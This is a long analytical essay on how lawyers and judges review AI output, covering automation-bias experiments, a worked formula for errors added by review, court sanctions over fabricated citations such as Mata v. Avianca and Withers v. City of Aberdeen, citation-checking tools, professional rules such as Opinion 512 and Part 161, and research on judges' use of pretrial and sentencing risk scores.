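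People can miss errors even when they have the means to check them. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment had the source table on the screen, next to the figure. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. They didn't slow down for errors, spending 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones.

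Legal errors probably follow a similar order. Invented cases are the easiest to catch, followed by inaccurate quotations. The hardest to catch is a real case, correctly quoted, that doesn't support the argument, because the reader has to understand the law to notice the problem.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because finding them means redoing some of the work, though not writing the whole brief again. A lawyer can run her own search before she reads the draft, or read the correspondence in the file and consider what she would have used. These checks work because they start from the case rather than the brief, but they take much of the time the AI saved.

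The study of military cadets and the public covers only one type of automation-bias error, errors of commission, and the wrong figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment were also all on the page. Catch rates from such experiments are weak evidence of how often a lawyer would notice a missing precedent. If she reads only the brief, her catch rate for omissions may be close to zero.

### Measuring reliance with two rates

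Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams measures it by how often a person accepts correct output and how often they reject incorrect output. Both rates are needed because a reviewer can score perfectly on the first by accepting everything, or on the second by rejecting everything.

Firms rarely know either rate. They may know how often reviewers change a draft, but a low figure could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them.

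### When review adds errors

Yin and colleagues calculate the errors left after review by multiplying the AI's error rate by the share of errors that the reviewer misses. This is accurate if reviewers never object to correct work and never make mistakes of their own. A fuller formula allows for both:

errors left = e(1 − c) + r[ec + (1 − e)w]

Here e is the machine's error rate, c is the catch rate, w is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and r is her error rate on work she redoes. The term before the plus sign covers the errors she misses. The square brackets contain all the outputs she rejects, both incorrect and correct, and multiplying by r gives the mistakes she makes when she redoes them.

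Suppose a firm has AI write 1,000 short case summaries, and a reviewer rewrites the ones she rejects. She rejects 60% of the wrong summaries and 4% of the correct ones, and she gets 20% of her rewrites wrong.

| | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries before review | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong summaries she misses | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong summaries she catches and rewrites | 30 | 6 |
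| Correct summaries she rejects and rewrites | 38 | about 40 |
| Mistakes in her rewrites | about 14 | about 9 |
| Wrong summaries after review | about 34 | about 13 |

The same reviewer, working in the same way, removes about a third of the weaker AI's errors but adds errors to the better one's work. At these rates, review stops helping when the AI's error rate falls below about 1.6%. Greater vigilance wouldn't fix this, because even if she caught every wrong summary at the 1% error rate, she would still leave about ten errors, since most of the summaries she rewrites were already correct.

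The result depends on r and w. If she got only 5% of her rewrites wrong, review would cut the ten errors to about six. If she instead rejected only 1% of correct summaries, review would cut the errors to about seven. In this example, the reviewer is much worse at the task than the machine, which is the position Bainbridge called impossible.

The formula also uses fixed rates, but the rates will probably change as AI improves. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which would worsen the result, but they may object less often to a system they have come to trust, which would improve the result. The rates also vary from item to item. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one figure was correct for a technical reason that few workers knew, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

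If the only possible answers are yes and no, overturning an answer always makes a correct one wrong or a wrong one correct. With the same catch and rejection rates, review would then raise the number of errors from 50 to 58, or from 10 to about 44.

Finally, the formula counts every error equally. If the reviewer removes six invented cases and introduces nine slightly inaccurate summaries, most lawyers would call the review a success. The example is a reason to find out which errors reviewers remove and which they add, not to abandon review whenever the machine is accurate.

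### Better AI and the temptation to stop checking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how long a sensible worker would spend checking if repairs were always sound. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it means losing 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that level, if the worker knows the error rate and checks for the best length of time, she lets errors through in 0.85% of tasks, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 2%. The better AI saves her checking time without reducing the number of errors in the finished work.

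This assumes that she knows the error rate. Lijo calculates that she would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below the threshold. If she wrongly believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is, she may save about 12 minutes a task but lose more than 33 overall, once somebody has dealt with the errors she missed.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, a worker divides limited effort among projects and puts less into each as AI improves. If she overrates the AI, she can cut back so far that a better system lowers the total value of her work. If she underrates it, better AI still raises that value, though more slowly. Both papers are theoretical on this point, and neither measures how far real professionals misjudge their tools.

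### Whether people and AI do better together

The case for human review usually assumes that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

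Whether people and AI did better together depended on who was better at the task. In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, so the people made the AI's results worse. When identifying birds, the AI scored 73% and people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

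Most of those experiments used older predictive systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways.

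Such averages hide a difference between receiving advice and having a conversation. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. They estimate that GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and that Llama-3.1-8B, although worse than the average person, raised it by 16. People improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they were not just copying. In a second dataset, 1,621 people worked alone or received fixed AI advice with explanations. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it.

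This is the best evidence that a person and a chatbot working step by step can do better than either alone. It also seems to contradict Jones and colleagues, who found that conversation made wrong advice more persuasive. The difference may be that Riedl and Weidmann's chatbots were helping people find an answer, while those of Jones and colleagues were instructed to argue for one. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to test her reasoning is closer to Riedl and Weidmann's case than one who asks it for the strongest argument for her client.

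The models in the dialogue experiment are old, and people can add less to the work of stronger ones. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, in their fact-checking task. The best arrangement still sent some uncertain cases to people, but it was barely more accurate than full automation. Fact-checking has a right answer and no client, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to legal argument. Accuracy is also only one reason to involve a person, and where the law requires a human decision, comparison with people working alone is more useful.

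### Explanations and evidence

A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so asking it for an explanation may not make its work easier to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones.

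| What participants saw with the wrong answer | Participants who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | 17.2% |
| Neither explanation nor sources | 21.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Sources only | 31.8% |

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If a chatbot tells a lawyer that a tenant's email counts as written notice because courts read such clauses generously, she has a second claim to check and no new way to check it. A link to a judgment, with the paragraph number, lets her read something the model didn't write. Participants in the experiment spent significantly more time on the task when they had sources, especially when the answer was wrong, which suggests that they used the sources.

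The meta-analyses seem less clear. The 2024 one found no significant effect of explanations, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. These results are compatible with the experiment, because if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their average score, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. The average score is therefore the wrong measure for a reviewer whose job is to catch those mistakes.

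Sources only partly solve the problem. When the model was wrong, more than two-thirds of the participants who had sources but no explanation still got the answer wrong. Sources also help mainly with errors in what the machine wrote, and less with what it left out. Working links to all nine cases make a brief easier to check, but none of them leads to the landlord's reply.

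## How do false arguments get past the lawyers who sign them, and what must a lawyer check?

False arguments mostly reach courts because the lawyers who sign them never open the cases they cite. Judges have described this lapse in sanctions orders since 2023, often in enough detail to show who wrote a filing and who was supposed to check it. Most of the orders concern invented cases, which anyone with a legal database can detect. They contain much less about precedents that were misread or left out.

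### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on an August 2019 flight from El Salvador to New York. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata had taken longer, so his lawyers had to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. One lawyer used ChatGPT to look for supporting cases, and another signed the brief. The brief cited six judicial opinions that did not exist, as Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) recount in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*. One of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a volume and page number, a named appeals court and the exact holding Mata needed.

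Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, and the court asked about them. Mata's lawyers responded with affidavits vouching for the opinions, although one of the lawyers had already been unable to find the full text of one case. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which refers to the federal rule that legal arguments must have a basis in existing law or a serious case for changing it. Restrepo and colleagues stress that he punished the lawyers for standing by the cases after others had questioned them, not for using ChatGPT.

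In 2023 a lawyer could still say he thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It had 1,455 entries in May 2026. According to Vaquill, a legal software vendor, it had 2,184 on October 10, including 1,492 from the United States. Williams gives the latest count, over 2,293. A British list by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in late October.

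These totals do not measure how often lawyers file false citations. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and Charlotin does not try to count fake citations that no court has dealt with. AI use has also grown, so the list could get longer even if each user became more careful. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the rate of text that detection software flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026.

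The list also overrepresents errors that are easy to expose. An invented case gets onto it because an opponent or judge searched for the case and found nothing. If a brief leaves out the best precedent, the client may lose, and nobody will attribute the loss to AI.

### Four signatures on six invented cases

The fullest account of how such errors get through is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a June order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi in a dispute over legal fees. Both sides cited cases that did not exist, a total of six across three filings. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the filings, and a Mississippi lawyer, known as local counsel, had a signature on them too. All four learned of the invented cases when Judge Sharion Aycock could not find them and ordered the lawyers to explain. The two sides had apparently not looked up each other's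 cases either.

Each of the four had failed in a different way:

- The plaintiff's out-of-state lawyer had an AI program draft her brief and did not look up the cases. She said that she had not known AI could invent them, and the judge did not believe her.
- The city's out-of-state lawyer used an AI research tool that, by her own first account, did not cover Mississippi. Her firm had a written policy that lawyers must verify the tool's output, and she was a partner there.
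- The plaintiff's local counsel discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague but did not check the citations.
- The city's local counsel had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read, and did not know that she was filing these.

The third lawyer's case is the most instructive because she did think about the argument. She could probably have explained and defended it in court, but she didn't know whether its sources existed. Understanding an argument and checking its sources are separate tasks, but a lawyer who has done the first can easily feel that she has done both.

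The city's lawyer pointed out that her legal propositions were correct even though the cases were fake. Judge Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting an Alabama federal court that had called the same defence "a stroke of pure luck" and had warned that leniency would tempt lawyers who are already confident of their conclusion to use AI unchecked. That confidence probably explains many filings with fake citations, since a lawyer who is sure of the law may treat the citation as a formality and see no reason to open the case.

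The judge found that the two who wrote the filings had acted in bad faith and that the two local lawyers had been careless. She fined the writers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from her court's district for two years. Each local lawyer had to pay $1,000 and leave the case. She had already cancelled the trial, and both clients now had to find new lawyers.

### When each person relies on another

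Courts have not treated local counsel consistently. In November 2026 Law360 reported, in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware had found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules over false authorities in a brief, but had imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the errors but said that he had received the filing at the last minute. Receiving a brief late explains why a lawyer did not read it, but is a weaker explanation for signing it. The Mississippi local counsel had also accepted responsibility, but they paid.

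When several lawyers handle a filing, each has a reason to think that another has checked it. In a January 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania described a memorandum written by a newly hired lawyer. Her supervisor asked the local counsel to sign and file it, but neither of them read the cases it cited. The supervisor then fired the new lawyer. The judge noted that the supervisor had not explained why she treated the mistake as a reason for dismissal rather than as a lesson.

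In *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), counsel at a large Delaware firm attributed the failure to a paralegal's review. Vice Chancellor Lori Will replied that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty of reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. According to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, she later fined the lawyer but not the firm. AI had revised the text of a brief. Using it at that stage is risky because a lawyer who has checked an earlier version may believe the checking is finished.

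Some lawyers may not have meant to use AI. A British blog post, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer shown during an internet search.

Punishment has not stopped the practice. Courts have gone beyond fines, and the law firm Steptoe reports that the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026. But the plaintiff's out-of-state lawyer in *Withers* apologised to Judge Aycock in January and, two months later, filed invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Personal experience may work better for some people. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*. Students who had come across fabricated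 citations several times rated their habit of verifying at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The ratings are self-reported, and students who check more will also find more fabrications.

### From invented cases to missing ones

The table lists the errors in a legal draft from the easiest to catch to the hardest, with a way to find each.

| Error | How a lawyer can find it | Example |
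|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the citation and compare the name | The six opinions in *Mata* |
| Wrong quotation | Open the case and search for the words | A Connecticut brief with made-up quotations from real authorities |
| Misstated holding | Read the case and understand what it decided | The "corrected" brief in *Leiske* |
| Missing authority | Search without relying on the draft | A brief that ignores a binding appeals decision |

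Even the first check can mislead a lawyer. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania filing that gave a plausible case name and a database number that led to a real decision in a different case. A lawyer who confirmed only that the number worked would have accepted the citation.

The entire Connecticut brief, which led to a sanctions order in *Davila v. Roblen, LLC*, would have passed the first check because the authorities existed. Much of the brief in *Leiske* would have passed too. The day after the opponents pointed out its errors, the plaintiffs' counsel filed a corrected version in which he had removed the quotation marks from the false quotations but kept the claims. The brief still cited one decision for the principle that people who manage others' affairs almost always have a financial stake in common with them. That decision concerned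 the use of company money for personal benefit and contained no such principle. Counsel would have had to read the case to fix this error, and Vice Chancellor Will ordered him to say whether he had read it.

Williams cites a New York judge who names "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings. A draft may cite real cases accurately but ignore the appeals court whose decisions bind the judge. American lawyers must tell the court about a binding decision that directly contradicts their position, but only if they know of it. A lawyer whose research tool never found the decision does not breach that duty, so the omission may never come to light.

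A draft can also contain the wrong argument even if none of its citations are false. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a Delaware patent case decided in August 2026, a lawyer used AI to draft a brief on how the court should interpret the terms of his client's patent. The draft included an interpretation different from the one his client had been advancing. He edited by jumping from section to section and missed a page, though he believed he had covered everything. The opponents spent time answering arguments that he then withdrew. Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves imposed no sanction, largely because the lawyer had disclosed the errors quickly and took full responsibility. He probably would have caught the problem if he had read the finished brief once from start to finish with his client's position in mind, whereas looking up every case would not have revealed it.

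### How often models invent cases now

Two widely cited studies, published in 2024 and 2025, found that general-purpose models answered 58 to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17 to 33% of the time. The models tested have since been replaced several times.

Newer models make fewer citation errors, but the improvement has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the oldest models' citations were invented or attached to the wrong case. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

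Even a low rate of false citations can affect many briefs. If errors occurred independently, a brief with nine citations would contain at least one false citation about 46% of the time at GPT-5.1's rate and about 11% of the time at the lowest rate. Errors probably cluster in difficult briefs, so the share of briefs affected would be somewhat smaller.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. John and colleagues gave three consumer systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked each to rate its confidence out of 10. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 9 or more on 6.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15% and Meta AI on 31.7%. The systems were weakest on problems about a 2018 change in the law, where their accuracy was 50 to 70%. The prompt told them to rule like a Supreme Court judge, which may have encouraged them to sound certain.

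Restrepo and colleagues warn that a run of correct paragraphs can make a reader less careful just before a fabrication. They derive this from a very simple mathematical model with values chosen for the example, so it does not show how often real systems behave this way. It is still a fair reason to keep checking after the first few citations.

### Software that checks the citations

AI might be able to detect citations that AI has invented. Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, about a quarter of them wrong. Most of the texts were extracts from appeal briefs filed before language models were in common use, with errors that the researchers had added. GPT-5 with search tools found the most errors, 84% (Williams gives the figure as 83%), but it flagged more correct passages than wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, raised far fewer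 false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors.

The ratio of errors caught to false alarms depends on how many errors a brief contains. The table shows estimates of how each system would do on a brief with 100 citations, seven of them wrong. The estimates assume that false alarms are spread evenly over correct citations, which is only roughly true.

| | GPT-5 with search tools | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
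|---|---|---|
| Errors found in the test | 84% | 63% |
| Flags in the test that were justified | 41% | 76% |
| Wrong citations found in the brief | about 6 of 7 | about 4 of 7 |
| Correct citations flagged in the brief | about 37 of 93 | about 6 of 93 |

With the first system, the lawyer would have to investigate 43 citations and would still miss one error, so she might as well look up all 100. With the second, she would investigate about ten and file the brief with three errors in it. Either system is useful as an extra check, and GPT-5 found more than ten slips that human authors had made in the original briefs, but the lawyer still has to look up the cases. Models have improved since this test, but part of the problem is access to sources. Many false alarms concerned real cases missing from the free database the systems searched, and page numbers are often available only from commercial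 publishers.

GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations, 53% of wrong page numbers, and 83% of misstated holdings, which take the most legal knowledge to catch. The holdings result is less impressive than it seems, because 258 of the 300 statements in that part of the test were false, so flagging every statement would also have done well. The benchmark contains no missing authorities.

### What lawyers gain from drafting with AI

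Lawyers take these risks because AI saves time, and randomised trials with law students confirm that it does. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023) assigned 60 students to complete legal tasks, such as drafting a complaint and a contract, with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster on every task, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Quality improved most among weaker students.

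*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial with 127 students and six tasks. Some students used o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length; some used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before answering; and some used no AI. This time both tools improved quality as well. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34 to 140% with o1-preview and by 38 to 115% with Vincent AI.

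Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but left some hallucinations in their finished work, while those using Vincent AI left about as many as students working without AI. This suggests that tools connected to real sources, such as Vincent AI, can save time without adding invented cases, at least on short tasks. But the participants were students who knew they were in an experiment, with no client and no filing deadline. The trials also used models that are now old and did not measure how long it takes to verify a brief to the standard a court expects.

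### What the rules require of a draft

Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules and its state equivalents, an American lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing. Courts judge the inquiry objectively, as of the moment of signing, so good intentions and later corrections are not a defence. Newer guidance applies this duty to the use of AI.

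The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024 to interpret the ABA's model ethics rules. Under the opinion, as Williams describes it, lawyers should reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do, or draw on someone who does, and should verify its output. How much they verify depends on the tool and the task. They may do less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

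New York's court system adopted Part 161 in March 2026, effective June 1. It contains a model rule that each judge may adopt. Under the rule, anyone who files a document must understand the capabilities and limitations of any AI tool they use, "carefully review" the filing, and "independently ensure" that it has no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, the filer certifies the review. The rule also covers people without lawyers, who are the least able to comply.

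In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in England considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources, such as official law reports or reputable publishers' databases, before relying on it in advice or in court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, and those who run firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to see that people comply.

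Suppose the tenant's lawyer has the agent's finished brief in front of her, with its nine cases.

| Source of the duty | What she must do with the brief |
|---|---|
| Opinion 512 | Decide how much to verify, given what she knows about this agent and this kind of task |
| Part 161, where adopted | Review the whole brief carefully, make sure that all nine cases are real, and sign |
| *Ayinde*, if she practised in England | Check all nine in an authoritative source, even if a colleague or her client supplied them |

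None of these explicitly requires her to look for a tenth case that the agent should have cited. Her general duty of competence covers that search, but her signature does not specifically certify that she did it.

### Do the rules demand evidence that nobody has?

Williams argues that these duties require information lawyers cannot get. To verify in proportion to the tool and the task, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at that task, how serious the failures are and how likely she is to notice them. Published studies cover a few tools, each at one point in time, and none measures all three. New York's state bar association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available. Without them, Williams says, institutions rely on procedures such as policies, training, pilot projects and human review. An auditor can confirm that these procedures were followed, but they don't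 show whether the reviewer catches the errors.

The orders give some support to this. Judge Aycock ordered the plaintiff's out-of-state lawyer to take a training course. Vice Chancellor Will asked the Delaware firm for its written AI policies, how it had communicated them and what safeguards it had, but did not ask how often its tool was wrong. The same substitution affects organisations with few resources. Guidance in New York tells legal aid providers to establish their own error rates, which a small office would struggle to do well.

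Private testing also proves less than it seems to. Suppose a lawyer compares 20 AI summaries with the originals and finds no mistakes. At the usual 95% confidence level, the error rate could still be as high as 14%. Her next task may also be different, and the supplier may have updated the model since the test. Under Opinion 512, she could still check less after such a test.

Williams contrasts briefs with software that sorts documents early in a lawsuit, when each side must hand over whatever is relevant. Courts have accepted this software for more than a decade because experts can measure its accuracy. The set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. But every brief is different, checking one thoroughly can take as long as writing it, and a single invented case is a failure even if the other 99 are real.

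Lawyers have always supervised people without measuring them, and no partner knows an associate's error rate per citation. This weakens Williams's argument but does not refute it. A partner sees the same associate's work for years and learns that she is careful with facts and weak on procedure, but a lawyer may use a model for only a few months before another replaces it, and the model's weaknesses need not resemble a person's.

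*Withers* is also weaker support than Williams suggests, because the lawyer ignored her firm's policy and did not verify at all. Williams blames the policy for requiring verification without specifying how much. But it was adequate for this error, since she would have avoided every false citation by looking up four cases (the number her own motion acknowledged). Even the best statistics on her research tool would have made no difference. In *Using AI for Legal Tasks*, the retired Florida judge Artigliere draws the better lesson that policies and certificates set out what lawyers must do, but do not make them do it under a deadline with a polished draft in front of them.

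### How far checking citations can go

The strongest reply to Williams is that a lawyer can check every citation without knowing how often the tool invents them. Williams concedes much of this, calling citation checking a defined task for which good tools exist. Better evidence about AI error rates would not change the duty either, because Part 161 and *Ayinde* require lawyers to check and do not let them rely on an estimate instead. Even if a model invented only one citation in a thousand, a firm that filed 300 briefs a year with nine citations each would still submit two or three fake cases a year if it did not check them.

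The reply also applies to quotations, which take a little longer to check, and in principle to holdings. If a brief cites nine cases, a lawyer can read all nine and decide whether each supports the sentence it follows. She should also confirm that no later court has overruled them, which the free databases often do not show. The obstacle here is time and skill. A lawyer may be tempted to read only the five cases that look important, but to choose them she must already judge where the tool is likely to be wrong.

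The reply does not work for jobs that are too large to check in full. A lawyer who has AI summarise 10,000 emails would defeat the purpose by reading them all. She has to check a sample, so she does need to know what error rate the sample can rule out and what rate is acceptable in the case. Opinion 512's proportional approach is the only practical one for such jobs, but Williams is right that lawyers have little to base it on.

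It does not cover omissions either, since the tenant's brief could pass every citation check while leaving out the landlord's reply. Artigliere argues that checking afterwards is necessary but not enough, and that lawyers must also exercise judgment during the work, when they choose the materials, frame the request and ask what is missing. He bases this on long experience as a trial lawyer and judge and gives no data. The evidence Williams wants would be most useful here. If agents overlooked an important document in one case file in five, the lawyer would have good reason to spend two hours reading the file herself, but if they did so in one in 500, she might reasonably spend those hours on something else. An omission rate would not show whether this particular brief has left something out.

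## Do judges still decide for themselves when a machine advises them?

Judges who receive a risk score often overrule it, and when researchers tested a score in a working court, it changed few decisions. Almost all of this evidence comes from American criminal courts, where the machine is usually a simple scoring formula. Judges there have largely kept deciding for themselves, although some seem to follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. It is much less certain that judges would also resist a written argument from a language model.

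### What goes into a risk score

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant may go home until trial. The judge can accept a signed promise to return or demand money bail, and people who cannot pay stay in jail. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released.

From 2011 to 2013, Kentucky rated defendants' risk with a formula that anyone could work out by hand. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists its 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points. A history of drug or alcohol abuse, earlier misdemeanour convictions and the lack of a settled local address each added two. The judge saw only the band that the total fell into. A defendant with all four of these factors scored 13, the top of the "moderate" band. If he also had no verified means of support, he scored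 14 and his risk became "high".

The Public Safety Assessment, a more recent tool, uses the defendant's age and criminal record, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates. It produces a score from one to six for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second set of rules turns these into a recommendation. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, most such tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning.

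The judge has information that the formula doesn't use. In Dane County, Wisconsin, this includes a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer may also describe the defendant's job, family and years in the area. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the influences on a judge's prediction into recorded facts (X), relevant facts that only the judge sees (U), and distractions such as fatigue or the defendant's demeanour (ε). The score depends on X alone. A judge who overrules the score may be correcting it with U or adding error from ε, and we can't tell which from the override alone.

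### The first field trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised field trial of a risk score in the courts, held in Dane County. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation only if the number was even. The published results cover 1,891 cases from the first year.

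Staff calculated the score in every case, so the researchers could also see how often judges agreed with a recommendation they had never read. The table uses figures from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| It favoured cash bail, judge released on a signature | 20.7% | 17.1% |
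| It favoured a signature, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail, in all | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but in the table that is the rate for judges who did not receive it. Those who did agreed slightly more often. Neither figure measures influence. A judge who would release nine in ten defendants without any advice will agree nine times in ten with an adviser who always recommends release. In Dane County, the judge's decision and the formula's recommendation were based on the same criminal record and often matched.

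The recommendation's influence shows in the 5.6-percentage-point difference between the two rates (standard error 2.0). If the recommendation never led a judge to decide against it, it changed about one decision in 18. That is roughly a fifth of the cases in which the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it. The overall share of defendants facing cash bail barely moved, so the advice seems to have had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did.

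Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the decisions improved. They counted it as an error if a judge released someone on a signature who then missed court or offended, or set cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it. The second error can't be observed in any single case, because nobody learns what that defendant would have done without bail. But because cases were randomised, the two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave if released on a signature. If more people in one group were released this way and behaved, judges in that group must have set unnecessary bail less often.

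By this method, seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to either kind of error. Following it automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because the recommendation was cash bail in more than a third of cases. The researchers later gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model since surpassed by newer ones, and its answers, which no judge saw, were too harsh in the same way.

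The trial took place in only one county, and the researchers call their analysis of this early data an illustration of the method rather than the final result. A judge who sees the score in half of her cases might also start to assess the other half in line with it, and the comparison would then miss some of the score's influence. Imai and colleagues tested whether one case affected another and report evidence that it did not.

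### Whom judges treat differently from the advice

Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. The advice still influenced judges. Offenders who scored just low enough to get the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Because people just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, this comparison isolates the effect of the advice, which a compliance rate doesn't do.

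Judges departed from the advice most clearly for young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised it by 15 points.

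This is good evidence that the judges kept control of the decision. They may have accepted the formula's prediction that a 19-year-old was likely to offend again and still thought prison was wrong for someone that age. The risk of reoffending is only one of the things that matter in sentencing, so a judge who overrides the score may accept the prediction but have a different aim.

In the courts that responded most to the scores, the gap between black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because judges used their discretion to treat high-scoring white defendants more leniently than black defendants with the same score. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in this gap, though they could not rule out a moderate one. They also found no robust fall in reoffending. Judges appeared to use the scores less as the years passed, although one might expect automation bias to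 make them defer more with familiarity.

### Overruling the score well and badly

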